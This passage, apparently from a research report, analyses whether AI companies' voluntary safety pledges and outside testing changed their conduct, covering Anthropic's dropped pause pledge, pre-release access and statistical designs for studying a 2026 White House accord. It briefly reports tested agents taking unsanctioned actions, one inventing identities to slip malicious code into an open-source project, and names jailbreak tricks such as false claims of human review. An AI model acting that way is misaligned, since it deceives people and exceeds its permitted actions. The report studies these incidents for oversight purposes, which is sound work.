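| OpenAI | December 2023: no further development of a model whose risk stays critical after safeguards | April 2025: still halt at critical capability, but requirements may loosen if a rival has weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put work on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | September 2025: may weigh a model's added risk against what rivals already offer |
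| Meta | February 2025: stop development if safeguards cannot lower the risk enough | April 2026: weaker, in the judgment of the institute's experts |

Anthropic's change to its pause pledge is the best documented. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that keep the risk acceptable.

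Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. In it, Anthropic lists measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic has not promised to wait when a close rival has weak safeguards.

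Anthropic also added obligations to publish reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, set public safety goals, and in some cases submit its reports to outside reviewers. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. In July, version 3.4 still included the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because a model could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that it was dangerous. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

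Accounts differ on how firm Anthropic's old pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. Version 2.2 of the policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival's model was already as dangerous and less well protected. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. If the insider is right, the pledge committed Anthropic to less than many people thought, because it allowed an exit in the situation where keeping it would hurt the company most.

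For the other three companies, the change is less clear. OpenAI said that before loosening its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Stelling and colleagues still give OpenAI the joint highest mark for its promise to halt development, while one of the institute's experts, judging a different part of the framework, objected that it "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors".

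Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google DeepMind's changes. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, has argued in general terms that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Meta's earlier pledge already applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not have covered a dangerous model that matched a rival's. The evidence that Meta went further in 2026 is an expert's judgment, and a researcher should compare the two texts before counting the change as a retreat.

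### What each explanation predicts

These revisions have three common explanations. Each predicts something different about how a company behaved while the pledge was in force and what it changed.

| Explanation | While the pledge was in force | In the revision |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge never constrained the company | No delays, withheld models or added safeguards that trace back to it | Practice stays the same afterwards |
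| It constrained the company until rivals caught up | Costly precautions while the company was ahead | Promises survive only where keeping them would not cost the company its position |
| The company corrected a badly designed rule | Trouble applying the rule, even when compliance was cheap | The faulty parts go and other protections replace them |

A company that never paused might have ignored its pledge, or it might have built its safeguards in time to avoid pausing. Anthropic says its policy was supposed to work in the second way, which looking only for pauses would miss. It is more useful to examine whether safeguards arrived earlier, or were stronger, than they would have been without the pledge.

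### Safeguards, delays and withheld models

The strongest case for an effect comes from a set of protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. Its policy required them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones, or once Anthropic could no longer rule this out. In October 2024 it published plans for the protections, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It put the protections in place in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

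Anthropic wrote the rule first, then published a plan to meet it, and then added the safeguard when the condition arose. That is an unusually complete chain for process tracing. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards at a reasonable cost, but it has an interest in saying so and might have built classifiers anyway. Some other companies now have similar classifiers. They may have copied Anthropic or had the same worries about biological weapons.

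ASL-3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025. On May 14 of that month, according to its own log of changes, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop, which it called a minor revision. Whatever the reason, this made the security requirement easier to meet just before it took effect, so the classifiers are better evidence of an effect than the security measures are.

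There is no documented case of Anthropic pausing training under the pledge. In version 3.0, the company says that a situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the pledge before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

An earlier episode supports the idea that parts of the rule were badly designed. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed tests. Competition is unlikely to be the main reason for a three-day delay. But a company that only wanted fewer obligations would also have extended the interval.

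A pledge that is hard to keep can also affect how a company assesses its models. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

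If Karnofsky is right, the pledge was not empty, because a rule that imposed no burden would not create such pressure. But the pressure might have changed Anthropic's findings instead of its safeguards. Researchers could test this by checking whether Anthropic changed its criteria after seeing a model's results, and whether outside testers agreed with its borderline judgments. In this case, Anthropic did take the extra step of publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work, as it had promised a few months earlier.

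The evidence from other companies mostly concerns releases that went ahead. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having high capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards in case such a model pursued goals of its own. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

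The same month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system without publishing a new risk evaluation. Google first told The Midas Project that tests of an older model covered the new version, and later said it had run additional tests. Neither case involved the pledge to pause, but a strict framework should have delayed releases like these. If Google ran the additional tests because of its framework, the framework had an effect that outsiders could not see.

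xAI's limit on lying may have had an effect after all. After Grok Code Fast 1, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on MASK, just under the 50% limit. xAI might have trained the model to be more honest in order to meet the limit, trained it for that particular test, or reached 49% by chance. Scores from earlier versions of the model would help show which.

Anthropic withheld a model, Mythos, from the public in 2026, but its pledge explains little of that decision. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, only after adding safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its safety framework, hacking ability called only for further assessment and did not trigger required safeguards. The Future of Life Institute notes that it was not among the thresholds in version 3.2 either. Since Anthropic was evidently willing to hold back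 a model for other reasons, it is harder to assume that its earlier precautions depended on the pledge.

### Weighing the explanations

Anthropic's classifiers are evidence against the claim that its safety framework never constrained the company. The same claim about its promise to pause is more plausible, unless Anthropic built the classifiers because it feared having to pause.

Competition explains the form of the revision well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy keeps the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, as this explanation predicts. But competition had not yet made the existing safeguards too burdensome to keep, though Anthropic expected it to at higher levels of capability. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or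 pausing, provided that their main rivals stopped too. Such an endorsement is consistent with wanting to pause and being unable to do so alone, but it requires no sacrifice until the rivals agree.

Bad design explains other parts of the revision. If no test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, it makes sense to replace a fixed list of safeguards with a reasoned report on the risks. But bad design does not explain why a promise to delay should depend on what rivals do. Most likely, the old policy did change Anthropic's safeguards while they were manageable, and the company then removed the promise to pause before it could become a serious burden.

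In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. Their prediction came true, but the policy may still have had an effect in the meantime. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the change a broken promise.

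New laws may also have weakened some pledges. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so it has a reason to promise less. This could have influenced Meta's April 2026 revision, but it can't explain OpenAI's, which came out five months before the law passed. It also doesn't explain Anthropic's well, because Anthropic had written a separate document to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the voluntary policy.

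Another test is whether Anthropic keeps the promise it made in version 3.0 of its safety framework to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. If it keeps them even when a rival gains customers by offering fewer restrictions, the remaining promise may be the reason, though fear of lawsuits or its staff's own convictions could also explain it. If it weakens them, even an unconditional promise was not enough to prevent the change. The risk reports it now publishes should record any weakening, and its internal messages from that time would show whether anyone cited the promise as a reason against it.

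## Testing by outsiders and the search for company responses

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, so readers depend on the company to record its failures. Outside testers can check some of what it says. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies would test new models together before release, and several leading companies now give governments access to do so. But testing makes a model safer only if the company fixes what the testers find. The most detailed study of whether companies do this found a public record of an adequate response to 25 of 179 serious findings.

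### Access before release

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described what the companies agreed to at Bletchley as "a landmark agreement". The written version, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much weaker. In it, governments and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, recognized the importance of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release. No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, so a company could refuse access without violating the text.

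In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to open their systems had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The AI Safety Newsletter, citing the same report, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the three and Google DeepMind as the exception. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it first. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The institute's first published results, announced that May in UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, came from models that were already public.

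Access then improved, though unevenly. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024, and that officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward. OpenAI gave both the British and the American institutes early versions of its o3 model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But Google, which had been the exception in 2024, told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing the model in March 2025. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that sixty British lawmakers had accused the company of violating its safety commitments.

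A member of Parliament later asked whether other companies had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer from the minister, Kanishka Narayan, who declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told Parliament the institute was getting early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the three companies that had withheld access in 2024. The third, Meta, was not on his list.

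In the United States, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Microsoft also made an agreement with the British institute, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

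It is hard to say how much of this Bletchley caused. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reportedly agreed to testing in May 2023, months before the summit. The British government had promised legislation to support the institute, which gave companies a reason to cooperate while cooperation was still voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the American agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release.

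The totals that governments publish don't help much either. The British institute had tested over 30 models by April 2026, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Neither figure shows what share of new models the testers saw before release, which is needed to calculate a compliance rate. Access can also be too limited to be useful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

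### What happened to 1,120 findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked at what companies did with the results of such evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

Most of these findings didn't call for a response from a particular company. Casper and colleagues kept 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

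For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. The other 25 (14%) had one. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding.

They also looked for effects on policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%. Only one case involved binding action. The attribution problem applies here too, because a legislator can cite an alarming test result to support a bill that was already written.

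Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. This does not mean that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems. Some companies also had little time to respond. The study came out on November 18, 2026, so a company had less than four months to answer a finding from August.

### The attribution rule

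Companies change their models constantly, so without a rule requiring explicit attribution, a researcher could match almost any finding to some later update. The rule also makes the coding easier to check, because each counted response should have a public statement behind it.

But companies have good reasons to fix a problem without saying so. Describing a fix can show attackers where to look for similar flaws, and admitting a weakness may help someone who is suing the company. A developer may also fix dozens of problems in one round of training and not list them. A search for company responses would count all of these fixes as missing, much as the White House study counted silence as failure.

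Fixes made before release are even harder to see. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament in April 2026, Narayan said the British institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". He listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose models the institute had tested, but he didn't link any specific change to a company or finding, so readers can't check his statement. If the institute found a weakness, the developer removed it and neither published anything, the finding would not be among the 154 or even the 1,120. Some of the most useful testing may therefore be missing from the study.

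The published findings may also be skewed the other way, toward problems that companies fixed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that some agreements contain an exit clause, which lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Companies would be most tempted to use it for problems they had not fixed. Funding may also influence what evaluators look for. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, were internal. It also finds that developers fund some of the outside evaluators they rely on.

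The rule can also give a finding too much credit. Suppose a company plans in March to add a filter in June. In May an institute reports a weakness that the filter would block, and in June the company announces the filter as its response. The announcement meets the definition, but the company would have added the filter without the report. Companies may be glad to share credit with a government that could regulate them.

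These two errors can be put into one formula. Let *a* be the share of the 25 counted responses that would have happened anyway, and *q* the share of the other 154 findings that led to a change nobody attributed to them. The share of findings that changed what a company did is then:

[25 × (1 − a) + 154 × q] / 179

| Counted responses that would have happened anyway (a) | Uncounted findings that led to a change (q) | Findings that changed something |
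|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 40% | 0% | 8% |
| 40% | 10% | 17% |
| 40% | 50% | 51% |

The values of *a* and *q* are invented, but the formula shows which error could matter more. Removing undeserved credit can lower the 14% only to zero, while counting unattributed fixes could in principle raise it to 100%. If a tenth of the 154 uncounted findings led to a change, that would more than offset ten undeserved credits. Researchers who want a better estimate should therefore start with the uncounted findings.

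### Two findings under the rule

Anthropic's work with CAISI led to a response that fits the definition. According to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests*, the company said the tests had revealed ways around its safety mechanisms, such as falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request or substituting characters in the text. Anthropic said it had patched the vulnerabilities, a specific mitigation that it made public and tied to the tests. The response should count if the finding also appeared in one of the 449 reports and met the criteria for significant risk.

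The patch is fairly good evidence that the tests had an effect, with some doubt about how much. Substituting characters is an old trick for getting past filters, and Anthropic's own testers may already have been working on it. The claim about human review is more unusual, so CAISI probably deserves more credit for that fix. Internal records could show when Anthropic first knew about each trick, but not whether the patches worked, since a filter that blocks one substitution may miss another.

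A finding from the British institute shows how a real response could go uncounted. In late July 2026, the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek reports that it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried and failed to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

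A response would count only if Anthropic announced a specific change and named these tests as the reason. But Meta and OpenAI also disclosed break-ins by their models that summer, and Anthropic had incidents of its own. If Anthropic trained its next model to stay within the limits of a task, it could reasonably cite its own incidents, or the whole series, without mentioning the British institute. The institute's finding would then be recorded as unanswered, even if Anthropic would not have made the change without it.

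Anthropic might also reasonably have decided that its existing safeguards were enough. The institute had switched off the filters that normally screen for cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. A public explanation of Anthropic's decision would help anyone assessing the risk, but it would not count either, because it isn't a mitigation.

### Logs, retests and weaknesses nobody reported

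Private disclosure logs would help most with fixes that companies don't announce. A log could record when the tester told the company about a weakness, whether the company already knew, what it changed and when it decided to make the change. The company could also deposit a dated list of known weaknesses and planned fixes before seeing the tester's report, so that the test isn't credited with fixes that were already planned. An outside body could then publish totals without revealing any particular flaw.

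*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the company and an oversight body both receive the full report, including confidential information, while others get anonymous summaries of recurring failures. Casper and colleagues suggest formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modeled on those in industries such as drugs and transportation. If companies had to answer every finding by a deadline, researchers would no longer have to guess what a lack of response means.

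Testers can check whether the logs are accurate by repeating the reported attack on the company's next model. If the attack still works, any earlier fix was inadequate or didn't last. If it fails, the report may have prompted a fix, or the new model may be better at refusing harmful requests in general. Testers should also try variations on the attack, in case the company has blocked only the exact version in the report.

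Testers have to use the same set-up each time, or a change in the test could look like a change in the model. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. If testers find a weakness in a chat window and later look for it in an agent that can run code, the two results are hard to compare.

Retests also need enough runs to distinguish a real change from chance. If the British institute repeated its July tests on later models, it might find unsanctioned actions in 4 of 122 runs, down from 10. Even if the true rate had not changed and the runs were independent, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six. With ten times as many runs and the same observed rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

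UK AISI is well placed to do this work because it has tested successive models since November 2023 and published an overview in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To connect reports with fixes, however, researchers need a result for each reported weakness on each later model, not just an average trend.

To measure the effect of reporting, researchers also need to know how many weaknesses disappear without being reported. Testers could search an old model for weaknesses that nobody reported at the time, then check whether the next model still had them. Suppose 14 of 20 reported weaknesses were gone in the next model, along with 10 of 20 similar unreported ones. Reporting would then have raised the share that disappeared by 20 percentage points, from 50% to 70%. Someone who looked only at the reported weaknesses might credit the testers with all 14 fixes, when about 10 would probably have happened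 anyway.

This comparison works only if the reported and unreported weaknesses are alike. Outsiders tend to find obvious flaws first, and companies may fix those soonest even without a report, which would make reporting look more effective than it was. A fix for a reported flaw may also remove several unreported ones, which would make reporting look less effective than it was. Withholding a random half of new findings would solve the first problem but would be irresponsible for anything dangerous.

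Even a precise answer would measure the effect of reporting a weakness, not the effect of promising to allow tests. Outsiders can test many models without the developer's help. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without company involvement, alongside others that METR carried out in partnership with the developers. A promise of access matters to the extent that it lets testers find problems they would otherwise have missed or found only after release. Researchers could estimate this by giving one team early access, asking another to test the same model with only public access, and comparing which problems each team found and which ones the company fixed.

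## The 2026 White House Joint Commitment and a study planned in advance

Researchers began studying most of the earlier pledges only after companies had acted on them or failed to. They can start sooner with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Its first deadlines fall on December 31, so a team can still choose its baseline, comparison group and scoring rules before anyone knows who complied. Even a careful study would give weak evidence, because there are only six signatories and two close rivals that did not sign. The organizers could get much better evidence by randomizing a few details, such as who receives an invitation first.

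### Five promises and two dates

The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on December 3. That evening the White House published dates for five promises. The first two columns below show the promises and dates as Stan lists them, and the third shows possible ways for researchers to score them.

| Promise | Due | What could count as a pass |
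|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | The company names a team whose job includes checking that its controls work |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | The company or the auditor confirms a signed contract that covers the controls |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | A public document gives a date for at least one control on hacking and one on biological threats |
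| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | The company publishes the standards, or the auditor confirms that they exist |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | The company gives the date of the meeting and the names of the members |

Press accounts disagree about how firm these promises are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House applied the words "will aim" to the measures in general, while Stan's list describes only the board meeting as an aim. Researchers should score the White House statement itself and keep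 a dated copy, since it appeared as a social media post.

Some of the wording is too vague to score. Faisal notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to cover. The September text is more specific. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. A scoring rule could borrow those terms, which would make it stricter than the December statement. That is acceptable as long as the researchers say so before the results come in.

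### Microsoft, Amazon and the missing comparison group

Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious companies to compare with the six signatories, because both develop advanced models and both sent someone to the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Neither signed, and the press accounts don't include the reason. They may have refused, or the organizers may not have asked them to sign that day. The reason matters because a company that refused an outside auditor would probably have been slow to hire one anyway, whereas a company that nobody asked might closely resemble the signatories.

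A researcher could ask both companies for their reasons, and their other choices also give a hint. Microsoft signed a British set of principles on AI two months later, so it can't be opposed to public pledges in general. Both companies joined the White House commitments of July 2023, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* records, and both signed the Seoul commitments. A comparison with them would therefore measure what the 2026 accord added for companies that had already made similar promises, but not the effect of making a first promise.

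The accord may also influence companies that did not sign it. Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the forum, so they may see the same templates and hear the same advice about auditors.

Researchers could add Apple, IBM, Mistral AI or DeepSeek to the comparison group, but these companies differ from the signatories in size, country or the kind of model they build. Among the signatories, Nvidia is an awkward case because it earns most of its money from chips, and some of the promises may require less of it than of OpenAI.

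### What the signatories were already doing

If a company already had an external auditor on September 28, the accord can't have caused it to hire its first one. At most, the accord could have stopped the company from dropping the auditor. So the first step is to record whether each of the eight companies met each of the five promises on the day before the signing. Rugaber and colleagues don't say which company had already taken which steps.

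Whether the companies had already met the auditor promise depends heavily on the rule for counting. The September text allowed them to use an "auditor or evaluator". By May 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the US government's testing center, examine their models. If those agreements count, four of the six had met the promise before they made it, and so had Microsoft. But under the same text, the outsider should also assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are working. CAISI can test a model thoroughly without learning whether the company itself would have detected a problem, so a stricter rule would not count these agreements. Under that rule, most or all of the six might have had no qualifying arrangement when they made the promise.

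Board committees raise the same problem. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, so Google, Meta and Nvidia would pass a loose rule without doing anything new. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee well before the accord. A better rule would require the committee to receive reports on the safety controls, as the September text describes.

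The study needs a baseline of September 28 to measure the effect of the accord as a whole, and a second baseline of December 2 to measure the effect of the deadlines. Hiring an auditor in October, for example, could be a result of the accord but not of the December schedule. Conduct was also changing quickly just before the signing. Rugaber and colleagues report that on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A study with an August baseline might credit that decision to the accord.

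Public documents won't fill every cell of the table. A signatory has a strong reason to announce that it has hired an auditor, while Microsoft might hire one and tell nobody. The gap between the groups would then reflect what they announce as well as what they do. Researchers can reduce this bias by sending the same questions to all eight companies, asking audit firms to confirm their clients, and searching equally hard for evidence about each company. If they still can't find out, they should record "unknown" and report the result twice, once counting every unknown as a pass and once counting every unknown as a failure.

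### Publishing the plan before the deadlines

Researchers register a study by depositing its plan, with a date nobody can alter, before they see the results. Free public registries, such as the one run by the Center for Open Science, accept these plans. The plan should contain the list of companies, the scoring rules, the baseline dates, the statistical test and the one result the team will treat as its main finding.

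Medical researchers have used registration the longest. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. We would expect this fall if researchers had previously been free to pick whichever outcome looked best, though better standard treatment or harder questions may explain part of it.

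Registration also works when the researcher doesn't run the program. The economist David Neumark committed to a detailed analysis of the US minimum wage increases of 1996 and 1997 before he had access to the data. Similarly, a team studying the accord can't control who signs or when, but it can commit to its analysis before January.

The plan should name one outcome, or one combined score, as the basis for its main finding and treat the rest as description. A team that tests five promises separately has five chances of a lucky result. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by five, which gives 0.01, but a comparison of these eight companies can't produce a p-value that low, for reasons explained below.

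The plan should also say how the team will interpret results that fit more than one explanation. Suppose Microsoft and Amazon both announce external auditors in January. A defender of the accord will say that its influence spread to them, and a sceptic will say that all eight companies were responding to the same lawsuits. If the researchers decide beforehand which documents, such as a Forum memo recommending auditors, would favor each explanation, they can't later choose the explanation that suits them.

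Even without a comparison group, if only two of the six companies have a new auditor by the deadline, the accord can have caused at most two to hire one by then. It might still have started work that finished in February, so the plan should also include later dates. No deadline covers whether the auditors complete anything, but researchers could check that in mid-2027.

### Difference-in-differences

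The standard way to use a before-and-after comparison together with a comparison group is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change among non-signers from the change among signers:

estimate = (signers after − signers before) − (non-signers after − non-signers before)

Suppose the researchers write a 20-point checklist on how well a company checks its own safety controls. The signers average 8 points in September and 14 in February, while Microsoft and Amazon average 9 and then 12. Then:

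estimate = (14 − 8) − (12 − 9) = 6 − 3 = 3 points

Looking only at the signers' change in score would suggest an effect of 6 points, and comparing the two groups only in February would suggest 2. The third method, which compares the two groups' changes, gives 3 points because it accounts for both the signers' lower starting score and the 3-point rise that happened without signing.

The method gives the right answer only if the signers would also have gained 3 points without the accord. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. The two groups can start at different levels, but they must have been changing at the same rate. There is reason to doubt that here, because three of the signatories had recently disclosed break-ins by their models, and a company that has had such an incident would probably tighten its controls faster than one that hasn't. If the signers would have gained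 5 points anyway, the true effect is 1 point and the method overstates it threefold.

Researchers usually check the assumption by looking at earlier periods. They could score archived documents from January and May 2026 to see whether the two groups were improving at a similar rate. That would be worth doing, but it can't remove this doubt, because the disclosures came in the summer and fall, and similar improvement in the spring is weak evidence of how each group would have reacted to them. A checklist also has a maximum score, so a company that starts with 18 of 20 points can gain only 2, however much the accord affected it.

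An American program to reduce pollution shows how important earlier trends can be. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Companies reached the second target a year early. But the agency measured the cuts from 1988, and releases were already falling before the program began. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded in 2007 that the later reductions were due more to that trend than to participation in the program.

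With only two non-signers, events particular to either company can also shift the estimate. The 3-point average rise in the example could be a rise of 5 points at Microsoft and 1 at Amazon. If Microsoft had gained only 1 point, perhaps because a safety manager left, the estimate would rise from 3 points to 5 even though the signatories' gain was the same.

### Synthetic control

If no single company matches a signatory well, a weighted mixture of several might. In a method called synthetic control, researchers choose the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that the mixture tracks the signatory as closely as possible before the pledge. They then treat the mixture's later path as an estimate of what the signatory would have done without the pledge.

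Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller applied synthetic control in 2010 to California's tobacco-control program, which voters had approved in 1988. They compared California with a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut, chosen from 38 states to match California's cigarette sales over the 19 years before the program. The two followed each other closely until the program began. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than the weighted average predicted.

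For the accord there would be two companies to mix:

synthetic signatory = w × Microsoft + (1 − w) × Amazon

Any mixture of Microsoft and Amazon has a score between theirs. If Microsoft scores 10 and Amazon scores 8 before the accord, and Anthropic scores 15, the closest mixture is Microsoft alone, which is 5 points too low. Researchers could accept the 5-point gap and look at how it changes, but they would then be relying on parallel trends again.

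Adding more companies would make it easier to match the past measurements, but the match would be less trustworthy. Frontier developers have perhaps three or four comparable measurements from before September. With ten other companies available, many different mixtures could match three measurements exactly, and each might predict a different result for February. A match by luck was much less likely for California, which had 19 yearly figures.

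### Twenty-eight groupings

A permutation test measures how unusual the observed gap between signers and non-signers would be if signing were unrelated to the outcome. It suits tiny samples because it doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. The researchers calculate the gap for the real grouping, then for every other way of dividing the same eight companies into groups of six and two. The p-value is the share of all these groupings with a gap at least as large as the real one.

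There are not many groupings to go through:

8! / (6! × 2!) = (8 × 7) / 2 = 28

The real grouping is one of the 28, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/28, or about 0.036. This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only gaps in the expected direction. Doubling it to allow for harmful effects gives 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Measuring more carefully or collecting a hundred outcomes per company would not lower the smallest possible p-value.

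In practice the test would rarely reach the limit. Suppose neither of the two non-signers, Microsoft and Amazon, hires an external auditor, and only four of the six signatories keep their promise to hire a new one. The other two signatories also show no change, because they already had an auditor or missed the deadline. Treating any two of these four unchanged companies as the non-signers would give the same result, and there are six such pairs.

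| Signatories with a new auditor | Companies with no change | Groupings with as large a gap | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 0.036 |
| 5 of 6 | 3 | 3 of 28 | 0.107 |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 6 of 28 | 0.214 |
| 2 of 6 | 6 | 15 of 28 | 0.536 |

The last row shows the result under the loose rule about auditors. If testing by CAISI counts, only Meta and Nvidia could show a change, and chance would match even the best possible result more than half the time. Dropping the companies that had already met the promise wouldn't help, because it would leave only Meta and Nvidia to compare with Amazon. That allows three groupings, so the smallest possible p-value would be one in three.

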